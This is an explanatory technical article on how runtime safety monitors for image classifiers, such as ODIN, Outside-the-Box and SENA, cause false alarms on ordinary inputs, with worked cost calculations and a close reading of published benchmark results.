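# How runtime monitors can lower a classifier's performance on ordinary inputs

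## What a monitor does to a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects each prediction of a machine-learning model while the system is operating. Engineers mostly attach monitors to perception models, the neural networks that turn camera images and other sensor signals into labels such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". These networks do well on average but still make mistakes, some with high confidence, and testing before deployment cannot cover every situation a car or drone will meet. The monitor discards predictions it classifies as unsafe before the braking or steering software can act on them.

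The simplest perception model to reason about is an image classifier, which assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. An ideal monitor would reject all of the classifier's wrong predictions and none of its correct ones. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that the true answer is not available at runtime. Real monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of error, usually that the input looks unlike the training data. Images that the classifier gets right can show the same signs. When the monitor rejects a correct prediction, it raises a false alarm and the system loses a good answer. Because a good classifier is right nearly all the time, on ordinary inputs there are far more correct predictions the monitor could reject than errors it could catch.

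### Where a monitor looks and how it decides

Two recent surveys sort monitors by whether they take measurements at the input, inside the network or at the output: *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) and *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025).

An input monitor examines the image itself. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably of an unfamiliar kind. The monitor works without access to the classifier, so it has no direct evidence about which images that classifier gets wrong.

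Monitors of internal activations check the values that neurons produce in the hidden layers. Cheng and colleagues describe a very simple version, in which the builder records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer across the data set, then widens that range slightly. At runtime the monitor rejects any image that pushes even one neuron outside its range.

Output monitors use the classifier's final scores. Most classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each class. The largest of these numbers is used to measure confidence, but it is a poor measure on its own. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence between 0.95 and 1. Dividing the raw scores by 3 before applying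 the softmax lowered these inflated confidences. With a cutoff at 0.6, the monitor could then filter out much of the clothing without reducing performance on the digits.

That cutoff is a rejection threshold, the score beyond which the monitor rejects a prediction. Most monitors can be described as a score and a threshold. With activation ranges, the score is the number of neurons out of range, and a later variant tolerates a set number of violations before it raises an alarm. Tightening the threshold can only add rejections, of both incorrect and correct predictions, and loosening it removes some rejections of each kind.

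Most of these scores measure how unfamiliar an input is. Of the sixteen methods that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate, ten target unfamiliar inputs of some sort, while only three are listed as capturing the network's own ordinary mistakes, such as missed objects. They conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Ferreira and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark of their own, most detectors of unfamiliar inputs produced many false alarms and missed many errors when judged on whether they detected the model's failures.

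When a monitor rejects a prediction, whether the prediction was correct or incorrect, the system uses a fallback instead. It may brake, go around for another landing attempt, switch to a backup sensor or hand over to a human. Some fallbacks carry their own risks. Ferreira and colleagues note that a handover can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

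### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

In-distribution (ID) data are drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers treat the held-out test split as ID because nobody can inspect that distribution directly. In most experiments, "ordinary inputs" therefore means the test split. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, and the label covers situations that have little in common with each other.

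One of them is novelty, where the true class of the input is not among the classes the model can output. A classifier that can output only "cat" or "dog" will always be wrong about a frog. Under covariate shift, the input looks different because of fog, blur or brightness but still belongs to a known class, so the classifier may well be right. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. A network that classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly was right on 80.4% after one step of brightening, 55.2% after two and 37.9% after three. Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to decide at which step the pictures became OOD.

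A monitor's decision can therefore look good or bad depending on what is being evaluated. In the table below, the fourth column shows whether the decision is right for a detector of OOD inputs, and the fifth shows its effect on the system.

| Input | Prediction | Monitor | As OOD detection | For the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | right | accepts | correct | right answer delivered |
| ID | right | rejects | OOD false positive | false alarm |
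| ID | wrong | accepts | correct | missed error |
| ID | wrong | rejects | OOD false positive | error caught |
| OOD | right | accepts | OOD input missed | right answer delivered |
| OOD | right | rejects | correct | false alarm |
| OOD | wrong | accepts | OOD input missed | missed error |
| OOD | wrong | rejects | correct | error caught |

For novel images the two rows with a right prediction on an OOD input are empty.

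The last two columns differ in half of the rows. Suppose the classifier misclassifies a ship from the ordinary test set as a plane, and the monitor flags the image. A benchmark for OOD detection counts this as an OOD false positive because the image came from the familiar distribution, even though the flag kept the system from acting on a mistake. An OOD false positive is a false alarm only if the prediction was correct. Conversely, flagging a brightened truck that the classifier recognised correctly counts as a correct detection, but it reduces the system's availability, its readiness to deliver correct service.

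*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set rejection thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.

### Ten thousand ordinary images

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a classifier receives 10,000 ID images and gets 9,800 right. A decent monitor rejects 60% of the wrong predictions and only 5% of the correct ones, so it catches 120 errors and raises 490 false alarms. The system then uses the remaining 9,390 predictions, of which 9,310 are right and 80 are wrong.

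With the monitor, the system receives a correct answer for 93.1% of the images, down from 98%, but the accuracy of the answers it does receive rises from 98% to about 99.15%. The 93.1% figure divides the 9,310 correct answers by all 10,000 images, so a rejected prediction counts as a missing answer. The 99.15% figure divides the same 9,310 by the 9,390 accepted predictions and leaves out the 610 rejected ones. Coverage, the share of all predictions that the monitor accepts, links the two figures. It is 93.9% here, and multiplying 99.15% by 93.9% gives 93.1%.

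Accuracy among accepted predictions is easy to raise. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, observe that a monitor which rejects every error scores 100% on this measure, even if it also rejects many correct predictions. They propose a second measure, the share of correct decisions, which is the number of correct predictions accepted plus incorrect predictions rejected, divided by the total number of predictions. In the example, this share is 9,430 out of 10,000, or 94.3%. Without a monitor it would be 98%, because accepting the prediction is the correct decision in 9,800 cases.

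The monitor improves the classifier by one reasonable measure and makes it worse by two others. Which measure matters most depends on what happens after a rejection. The 99.15% is probably the most important figure if a clerk has time to look at each rejected image, but the 490 needless stops matter more if each rejection makes a vehicle brake.

### When an alarm is worth its price

Let each rejection cost *r* and each delivered error cost *e*, in whatever unit suits the application. Without the monitor, the example system pays for 200 errors, or 200*e*. With it, the system pays for the 80 errors that remain and for 610 rejections, or 80*e* + 610*r*. The monitor is worth having if the second sum is smaller:

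80*e* + 610*r* < 200*e*, which gives 120*e* > 610*r*, which gives 120/610 > *r*/*e*.

The fraction 120/610 is the alarm precision, the share of rejected predictions that were wrong. The same steps work for any numbers, so a monitor is worth using only if its alarm precision exceeds *r*/*e*. Here the precision is 19.7%, so the penalty for a delivered error must be more than about 5.1 times the penalty for a rejection. Condessa and colleagues prove a more general theorem for comparing any two rejection settings, with the penalty for an error fixed at 1, which reduces to this rule when one of the settings is "reject nothing".

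The monitor's alarm precision is below 20%, even though it is twelve times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a right one, because right predictions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. For every 12 wrong predictions it rejects, it also rejects 49 right ones. Precision falls further if the classifier improves and the monitor's two rejection rates stay the same. At 99.5% accuracy, 10,000 predictions include 50 errors. The monitor catches 30 of them and rejects about 498 correct predictions. Alarm precision drops to 5.7%, and the monitor is worth using only if an error is more than 17 times as harmful as a rejection. A monitor that was worth using with one classifier may therefore not be worth using with a more accurate one.

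The rule is crude because it treats all errors as equally bad. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a perception system that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which may not affect how the vehicle behaves, whereas missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. The consequences of triggering the fallback vary too. The rule is still a useful first test, and it needs only labelled data and a rough idea of how bad an error and a fallback each are.

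The result also depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose 100 novel images are added to the 10,000 ordinary ones, and the monitor rejects 80 of the novel images. Every prediction on a novel image is wrong, so all 80 rejections catch errors. The monitor now has 200 good alarms out of 690, a precision of 29%, and the cost of an error needs to exceed only about 3.45*r*. The next table continues the series, with the monitor still rejecting 80% of novel images.

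| Novel images added | Errors caught | All alarms | Alarm precision | The monitor pays if *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 610 | 19.7% | 5.08*r* |
| 100 | 200 | 690 | 29.0% | 3.45*r* |
| 1,000 | 920 | 1,410 | 65.2% | 1.53*r* |
| 10,000 | 8,120 | 8,610 | 94.3% | 1.06*r* |

The monitor is identical in all four rows and loses the same 490 correct answers each time. It appears to perform very well on a test set with as many novel images as ordinary ones. But a road vehicle meets unknown kinds of objects in fewer than half its frames, and its builders can usually only guess how often.

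The kind of OOD input matters as much as the number. In another example, 100 mildly brightened images replace the 100 novel ones, and the classifier is still right on 80% of them. The monitor again rejects 80 of the 100, but this time regardless of whether the answer is right, so about 64 of the rejections are false alarms and 16 are caught errors. Precision is 136/690, or 19.7%, the same as with no OOD images. On an OOD benchmark, this monitor would score as detecting 80% of the shifted images, yet the system would be no closer to breaking even.

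*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reasoning experimentally, using monitors that watch a simulated robot arm and stop it for a fresh attempt when they predict failure. The paper derives a break-even false-alarm rate, the largest share of otherwise successful attempts that a monitor can interrupt before it does more harm than good. This rate rises with the frequency of failure and the time saved by stopping early, and falls as resets require more resources. Even an idealised detector that recognised every failure immediately had a break-even rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor with its threshold tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate used more resources per completed task than never intervening. The real monitors were acceptable by conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but they did not improve on never intervening in any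 of 15 comparisons of resource use.

Those monitors judged robot actions, and every failure in the data ended in a timeout. A missed failure therefore wasted little besides time, so *e* was not much larger than *r*. Where a missed error can injure someone, a system can tolerate many more false alarms than those monitors could. The study's 5% target for false alarms is still relevant, though, because OOD research also uses a 5% figure.

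### The 95% convention

To compare detectors without having to weigh the harm of different errors, many OOD studies follow a convention of setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID data. They then report the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. This share is the FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and lower is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 66.5% over three sets of OOD images and 14 classifiers of ImageNet, a large image collection with a thousand classes.

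FPR95 does not reflect the other 5% of the ID data, which the detector rejects. That share is the same for every detector, so it cannot help rank them, but it is large for a deployed system. A detector with an FPR95 of 0% still rejects 500 of every 10,000 ordinary images. The classifier in the worked example makes only 200 errors on those 10,000 images, so at least 300 of the 500 rejected predictions are correct, even if the detector catches every error. If the detector rejects correct and incorrect predictions at the same rate, the system loses 490 correct predictions and avoids 10 errors. Alarm precision on ordinary inputs is 40% in the first case and 2% in the second, although FPR95 is 0% in both.

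Authors also disagree about which class is positive, which makes it harder to recover the lost share from a published table. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the monitor accepts. Ferreira and colleagues count a justified rejection as a true positive and the rejection of a valid input as a false positive. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets the threshold to catch at least 95% of the anomalies and reports the share of clean inputs flagged at that threshold. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses both conventions on one page. Its general false positive rate counts flagged ID inputs,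 while its FPR95 counts accepted OOD inputs, and it notes that other studies do the reverse.

An FPR95 of 30% can mean either that the monitor accepts 30% of unfamiliar inputs while rejecting 5% of ordinary ones, or that it rejects 30% of ordinary inputs in order to accept no more than 5% of unfamiliar ones. Out of 10,000 ordinary images, the monitor would reject 500 in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

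## Traffic signs and CIFAR-10: three monitors that made the classifier worse

Ferreira, Arlat, Guiochet and Waeselynck measured such losses in a 2021 study, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They attached three monitors in turn to an image classifier. The system cancelled the prediction whenever a monitor raised an alarm. On ordinary test images, every combination of classifier and monitor scored lower than the classifier alone.

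The classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. The ID data were CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The researchers also assembled 79 benchmark datasets with five kinds of OOD data: new classes, noise, anomalies, distributional shifts and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. The classifier is always wrong on inputs from new classes but can still be right on the other four kinds.

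### How the monitors work

ALOOC, named for adversarially learned one-class classification, is an input monitor that reconstructs each image, as an autoencoder does. Its training uses two competing networks. One learns to restore training images that have had noise added, and the other learns to distinguish restored images from genuine ones, which pushes the first to produce more convincing restorations. At runtime, the monitor restores the incoming image and raises an alarm if the difference from the original, called the reconstruction error, exceeds the threshold. The monitor could restore a sign half hidden by a sticker badly even though the classifier still classifies it correctly.

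*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) proposed monitoring the hidden layers because networks do not learn to lower their confidence on novel inputs. Its monitor refines the minimum-and-maximum check on single neurons. As *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure, the builder records the values of all neurons in one layer for each class, sorts these records into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, which sets a permitted range for every neuron. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's neuron values fall outside every box for the predicted class.

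Several boxes can reject combinations of values that a single range per neuron would accept. Suppose stop signs in the training data produce either a high value in neuron A and a low one in neuron B, or the reverse. An image with high values in both neurons would fall within each neuron's range, but two separate boxes would reject it. The builder can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then accept more novel images.

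ODIN uses the classifier's output scores. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined two techniques. The first is temperature scaling, which divides each raw score by a constant *T* before the softmax. The confidence in the top class *c* is then

*S* = exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*),

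where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the raw score of class *j* and the sum runs over all *N* classes. Dividing by 3, as Cheng and colleagues did with their digit classifier, is a mild version. ODIN uses a much larger *T*, which pushes every confidence towards 1/*N*. The tiny differences that remain still carry information. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, they depend mainly on how far the largest raw score stands out from the rest.

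The second technique changes the image slightly. ODIN calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's loss, a step that *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) describes as passing the gradient back to the input. It then shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top confidence and runs the altered image through the network. This tends to raise the confidence more for ID images than for OOD images. If the new confidence is at or below the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

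### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The benchmark's scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC). For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to raise an alarm, the formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

If the task is to detect the classifier's errors, TP is the number of errors rejected, TN the number of correct predictions accepted, FP the number of correct predictions rejected (false alarms), and FN the number of errors accepted. The result is 1 when every decision is right, around 0 when the alarms have no relation to the errors, and −1 when every decision is wrong. The hypothetical monitor that caught 120 errors scores 0.32, well above chance, even though it also rejected 490 correct predictions.

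A classifier with many classes needs a more general version:

MCC = (*a* − Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*t*<sub>k</sub>) / √((1 − Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>²)(1 − Σ *t*<sub>k</sub>²)).

Here *a* is the share of images classified correctly, *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of predictions that are class *k*, and *t*<sub>k</sub> is the share of images that belong to class *k*. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, a score of 0.74 corresponds to roughly 77% accuracy. On GTSRB, a score of 0.96 corresponds to about 96% accuracy.

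### The results on ordinary images

LeNet alone scored 0.96 on GTSRB and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the scores with each monitor attached and the loss relative to LeNet alone. The last column gives the share of predictions a monitor would have to cancel at random to bring LeNet down to the same score.

| ID data | Monitor | Score with monitor | Relative loss | Random cancellations with the same effect |
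|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ALOOC | 0.51 | 47% | 55% |
| GTSRB | Outside-the-Box | 0.64 | 33% | 38% |
| GTSRB | ODIN | 0.50 | 48% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOOC | 0.53 | 28% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outside-the-Box | 0.61 | 18% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 0.64 | 14% | 13% |

The last column assumes that a cancelled prediction counts as an extra label, "rejected", which is never the right answer, and that all classes are equally common. The second assumption is only approximately true of GTSRB but makes little difference.

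All three monitors lowered performance more on traffic signs, where the classifier was better, than on CIFAR-10. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which alarm precision fell as the classifier improved. But two datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the thresholds differed between them.

The size of the drop is more informative than its direction. If cancelled predictions count as an extra wrong label, even a perfect monitor, which cancels every error and nothing else, would only raise LeNet's score from 0.74 to about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and leave it at 0.96 on GTSRB. Any real monitor would therefore probably lower the score a little. But a fall from 0.96 to 0.50 implies that the system lost more than half of its correct answers.

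### A false-positive rate that does not fit

The benchmark's results for novel classes list a false-positive rate of 0.99 for ODIN on GTSRB. If this is an OOD false-positive rate, ODIN flagged 99% of the ordinary traffic signs, which is hard to reconcile with a combined score of 0.50.

If the system delivered only 1% of its predictions and all of them were correct, the combined score would be about 0.07 with "rejected" as an extra label. Recording each cancelled prediction as one fixed traffic-sign class gives almost the same score. To reach 0.50, the system would need to deliver at least 40% of its predictions.

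The researchers may instead have dropped cancelled predictions and scored only the rest. A score of 0.50 would then be possible only if the classifier were far less accurate on the few signs with the highest ODIN confidence scores than on signs in general. Dropping cancelled predictions should also have raised at least some of the six scores, as it does for any monitor that rejects errors more often than correct answers, but all six fell. The researchers therefore probably counted cancelled predictions against the system, and the 0.99 and the 0.50 probably come from different conditions.

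ODIN's thresholds suggest how that could happen. They were 0.0237 for GTSRB and 0.1007 for CIFAR-10, barely above 1/43 (0.0233) and 1/10. At a temperature of 1,000, a common choice for ODIN, a traffic sign passes the first threshold if its top raw score exceeds the average raw score by about 19. Raising the threshold to 0.0240 would increase the required gap to about 31. A small difference in the temperature, the pixel changes or how the images are prepared could therefore turn a monitor that rejects half the signs into one that rejects nearly all of them.

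The two figures would also be compatible if the false-positive rate followed Liang and colleagues' convention, which treats ID images as the positive class. The 0.99 would then be the share of novel images that ODIN accepted. This seems less likely, because Ferreira's later papers count rejecting a correct prediction as a false positive.

The published numbers do not show which of these explanations is right, but the experiments' code is public, so rerunning them could. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the module containing the classifier under test, *PRDC_2021_SUT_module*, with the exact versions of the libraries it needs. The entry shows one fork and no licence, so there is little sign that other groups have built on the module. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the six scores on ID data.

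### Better than random, and no better than random

According to the benchmark's abstract, the monitors are no more accurate than a random monitor, but the discussion of the ID results describes them as better than random. The two statements probably refer to different comparisons.

The abstract summarizes results on 79 datasets of OOD images, which test whether the monitor's alarms are more accurate than chance. The ID scores measure the classifier and the monitor together. All six are well above 0, the score for random guessing, but mostly because of the classifier. A monitor that cancelled each traffic-sign prediction with 50% probability would still leave a combined score of about 0.55, assuming again that a cancelled prediction counts as an extra label. This is higher than the scores with ALOOC and ODIN. On CIFAR-10, the same random monitor would leave a score of about 0.41, and all three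 monitors did better.

Even the comparison with a coin makes the monitors look too good, because the actual alternative on ordinary images is to run the classifier without a monitor. The classifier alone scored higher in all six cases.

### How much depends on the set-up

The researchers tuned thresholds on ID data only, and chose some of them by hand. This put ODIN at a disadvantage compared with its original design. Liang and colleagues selected its temperature, pixel change and threshold using an OOD dataset, so that it accepted 95% of ID images. According to *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), they tried 21 sizes of pixel change on an equal mix of ID and OOD images, and repeated the search for each new OOD dataset.

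The builder of a deployed monitor cannot know which unfamiliar images will arrive, so tuning on ID data is the more realistic test. But tuning on ID data does not explain the large losses on ID images. If ODIN had accepted 95% of ID images, its combined score would have stayed at about 0.91 on GTSRB and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, even if it had picked the rejected 5% at random. Most of ODIN's loss on traffic signs must therefore come from its threshold, and a poor threshold can ruin the results even when the monitor's own score is useful.

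The choice of LeNet also matters, particularly for Outside-the-Box, because the boxes can separate familiar from unfamiliar images only if the network's hidden layers do. A network that gets 77% of CIFAR-10 right has probably learned cruder features than the one Guérin and colleagues used, which gets 93.7% right. Later experiments by some of the same researchers support this.

### SENA: learning from the classifier's mistakes

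*SENA* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce false alarms by changing what the monitor learns. Outside-the-Box learns what familiar activations look like, while SENA also uses the activations of training images that the classifier got wrong.

The builder makes one monitor per class. For the class "ship", the builder runs the classifier on all the training images of ships and stores the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer in two sets, one for ships the classifier recognised and one for ships it missed. The first set is usually much larger and contains outliers, so the builder uses a density estimate to select the most typical examples, equal in number to 10% of the training set. SENA then computes the distances among these typical examples and the distances from them to the missed ships. The two groups of distances overlap, and the threshold is the mean of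 the distances in the overlap plus one standard deviation.

When the classifier labels a new image "ship", SENA measures the average distance from the image's activations to those of the typical ships and raises an alarm if that average is above the threshold. It uses no OOD data and sets the threshold automatically.

SENA sets the ship monitor's threshold using ships that the classifier mistook for something else. At runtime, however, the monitor checks images that the classifier calls ships, so it has to catch trucks or planes mistaken for ships, and SENA didn't use those errors to set the threshold. The classifier also makes few errors on the training set, because it learned from those images. If it misclassified no training ships, SENA uses the largest distance between typical ships as the threshold.

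Ferreira and colleagues compared SENA with Outside-the-Box and three simple output monitors in 38 experiments. The output monitors used the largest softmax confidence, the largest raw score, and the energy (a single number computed from all the raw scores). For these monitors, they chose the threshold with the best MCC on the training set. The classifiers for colour images were ResNets, a deeper and more modern design than LeNet. The task was OMS detection, so only alarms on wrong predictions counted as correct.

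The next table shows averages of their MCC results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each average covers six sources of novel images or eight kinds of image transformation.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, novel | CIFAR-10, shifted | SVHN, novel | SVHN, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-the-Box | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SENA | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Energy | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
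| Largest raw score | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Largest softmax confidence | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Outside-the-Box, one of the three monitors that the 2021 abstract described as no better than random, was now far above chance. The classifier was better and the definition of a correct alarm was different, so the experiments do not show why the monitor improved, but they do show that the 2021 result does not hold in every setup. SENA's extra information about mistakes gave it no clear advantage over Outside-the-Box, which did as well on novel images and better on shifted house numbers.

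The scores are much less informative about ordinary images. Ferreira and colleagues chart false-alarm rates by category of OOD data and give no separate figure for the ID test split. In the novelty experiments, however, every false alarm must be on an ID image, because the classifier is always wrong about a novel one. The researchers describe Outside-the-Box and SENA as having fewer false alarms in these experiments, although they also single out the softmax monitor as useful against false alarms.

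A monitor can have a high MCC on a test set with many novel images while rejecting many of the classifier's correct predictions on ordinary ones. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 novel images and 10,000 ID images, of which the classifier gets 9,300 right. A monitor that rejects 90% of the novel images, 60% of the errors on ID images and 15% of the correct predictions would have an MCC of 0.73, in the range of the better results above. On the ID images alone, it would reject 1,395 correct predictions to catch 420 errors, and its MCC would be 0.30.

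On shifted images, Outside-the-Box and SENA raised what Ferreira and colleagues describe as a huge number of false alarms. The output monitors raised fewer but missed many errors. Ferreira and colleagues also found that correct and incorrect predictions on ID data can have very similar activations, which may partly explain these results. If the activations for a misclassified ship are as close to those of typical ships as the activations for a correctly classified one, no distance threshold can reject the first and keep the second.

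### Combining Gaussian ranges with boxes

Hashemi and colleagues' results are clearer about ordinary images because they fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. They set each monitor's threshold so that 90% of correctly classified ID images raised no alarm, then measured how many errors it caught. Each monitor therefore flagged about one in ten correct answers on ordinary images by design.

The starting point was a Gaussian monitor, which fits a bell curve to each neuron's training values for each class and keeps the range that contains about 95% of them. This excludes rare outliers, which would stretch a box drawn around all the data. With many neurons, almost every image has a few values out of range, so the monitor raises an alarm only if too few neurons are within their ranges. Its weakness is that it treats neurons separately. The combined monitor first sorts the activations of each class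 into clusters, as Outside-the-Box does, and then fits Gaussian ranges within each cluster.

The table below gives the share of the classifier's errors on ID images that each version caught.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Combined, three clusters | 21.71% | 49.93% |
| Gaussian, no clusters | 5.20% | 21.65% |
| Earlier Gaussian monitor | 10.82% | 41.13% |

A monitor that rejected 10% of all predictions at random would catch 10% of the errors. On CIFAR-10 the earlier Gaussian monitor was therefore hardly better than chance at detecting errors. The version without clusters was worse than chance, unless its actual false-alarm rate was well below 10%. That is possible because its threshold is a whole number of neurons, which may not have given a rate of exactly 10%.

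The combined monitor was an improvement, but it catches 21.71% of errors and rejects 10% of correct predictions. It therefore still rejects more correct predictions than incorrect ones unless the classifier is wrong on more than 31.5% of images. For the traffic-sign monitor, the threshold is 16.7%. If a classifier reads 96% of signs correctly, as LeNet did in 2021, that monitor would catch 200 of the 400 errors in 10,000 images and reject 960 correct predictions. Using it would be justified only if an error did at least 5.8 times as much harm as a rejection.

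On CIFAR-10, Hashemi and colleagues also tested a multivariate Gaussian monitor, which models all the neurons jointly. Without clusters, it caught 24.21% of the errors on ID images, slightly more than the combined monitor's 21.71%, and adding clusters made it worse. Whether the monitor used values from before or after the activation function mattered much more. The combined monitor's result came from the last hidden layer's values before this function, which sets negative values to zero. With the values after it, the best version caught only 1.58% of the errors.

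## What a perfect out-of-distribution detector would still get wrong

The monitors attached to LeNet were poor at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. To test whether better detection would solve the problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that never confuses the two. It still rejected correct predictions and accepted wrong ones, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

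### The model scope

Let *f* be the classifier and Ω(*x*) the true label of an input *x*. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the classifier is right:

*D*<sub>f</sub> = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

An ideal OMS monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. With 0 for "accept" and 1 for "reject",

*m*<sub>OMS</sub>(*x*) = 0 if *x* is in *D*<sub>f</sub>, and 1 otherwise.

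An ideal OOD monitor has the same form but uses the set of all ID inputs, *D*<sub>ID</sub>:

*m*<sub>OOD</sub>(*x*) = 0 if *x* is in *D*<sub>ID</sub>, and 1 otherwise.

The second formula does not include the classifier *f*. If an engineer replaces the classifier with a more accurate one trained on the same data, the ideal OMS monitor changes because the new classifier has a different scope, but the ideal OOD monitor stays the same. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a proxy for OMS detection. They attribute the use of this proxy to the belief that what a network has learned is equivalent to the information in its training data.

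The ideal OOD monitor rejects OOD inputs that the classifier gets right and accepts ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whereas the ideal OMS monitor does neither. The classifier gets no novel images right, so rejecting them loses no correct predictions, but the OOD monitor still accepts the ID errors.

The boundary of *D*<sub>ID</sub> is also hard to locate. Guérin and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that, for data as complex as images, a new example almost never lies within the convex hull of the training set (the set of all weighted averages of its members). By that standard, even the ordinary test split is outside *D*<sub>ID</sub>, and only the training images are unambiguously ID. Asking people to label the OOD images doesn't solve the problem either, because images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for the network.

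### Rejecting every brightened image

The CIFAR-10 test split has 10,000 images, so the accuracies at each brightness level convert directly into counts. The table shows what happens if someone declares a level OOD and a perfect detector rejects every image at that level. Factor 1 is the original image, and *e* and *r* are again the penalties for a delivered error and for a rejection.

| Brightness factor | Correct predictions discarded | Errors caught | Alarm precision | Rejecting all pays if *e* exceeds |
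|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,370 | 630 | 6.3% | 15.9*r* |
| 2 | 8,040 | 1,960 | 19.6% | 5.1*r* |
| 3 | 5,520 | 4,480 | 44.8% | 2.2*r* |
| 4 | 3,790 | 6,210 | 62.1% | 1.6*r* |

At factor 2, the detector discards about four correct predictions for every error it catches. An ideal OMS monitor would reject the same 1,960 errors and keep the 8,040 correct predictions.

If someone decides that OOD begins at factor 3, a perfect detector accepts all 10,000 images at factor 2, and the system receives all 1,960 errors but loses no correct answers. A perfect detector that counts factor 2 as OOD rejects all of those images, so the system loses 8,040 correct answers. The detectors differ only in the definition of OOD that a person chose, and each would score 100% on a benchmark that used its own definition.

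### Simulating the perfect detector

A perfect OOD detector is easy to simulate because the images in a benchmark are already labeled ID or OOD. Guérin and colleagues used those labels as the detector's decisions and compared them with the classifier's errors.

The experiments used three image collections as ID data: CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Each collection had nine OOD sets. Three contained novel images from other collections, three contained test images that were brightened by a factor of 3, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks. Testing these 27 pairings on two network designs, a ResNet and a DenseNet, gave 54 scenarios.

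For OMS detection, precision is the alarm precision used throughout, and recall is the share of the classifier's errors that the monitor rejects. The detector's measured precision was 1 for novel images in every scenario, as it must be. It was clearly lower under covariate shift and adversarial attack, because the detector rejected the many shifted or attacked images that the classifier still got right.

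The perfect detector's median recall over the 18 novelty scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. All of the missed errors were on in-distribution images. Recall was even lower for covariate shift and attacks.

The brightness figures help explain why. With 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened by a factor of 3, the detector would catch 4,480 errors and miss the 630 on the originals, a recall of 88%. With the milder factor of 2, it would catch 1,960 and miss the same 630, reducing recall to 76%. A milder shift causes fewer errors, so a larger share of all errors occurs on ordinary images, which a perfect OOD detector does not flag.

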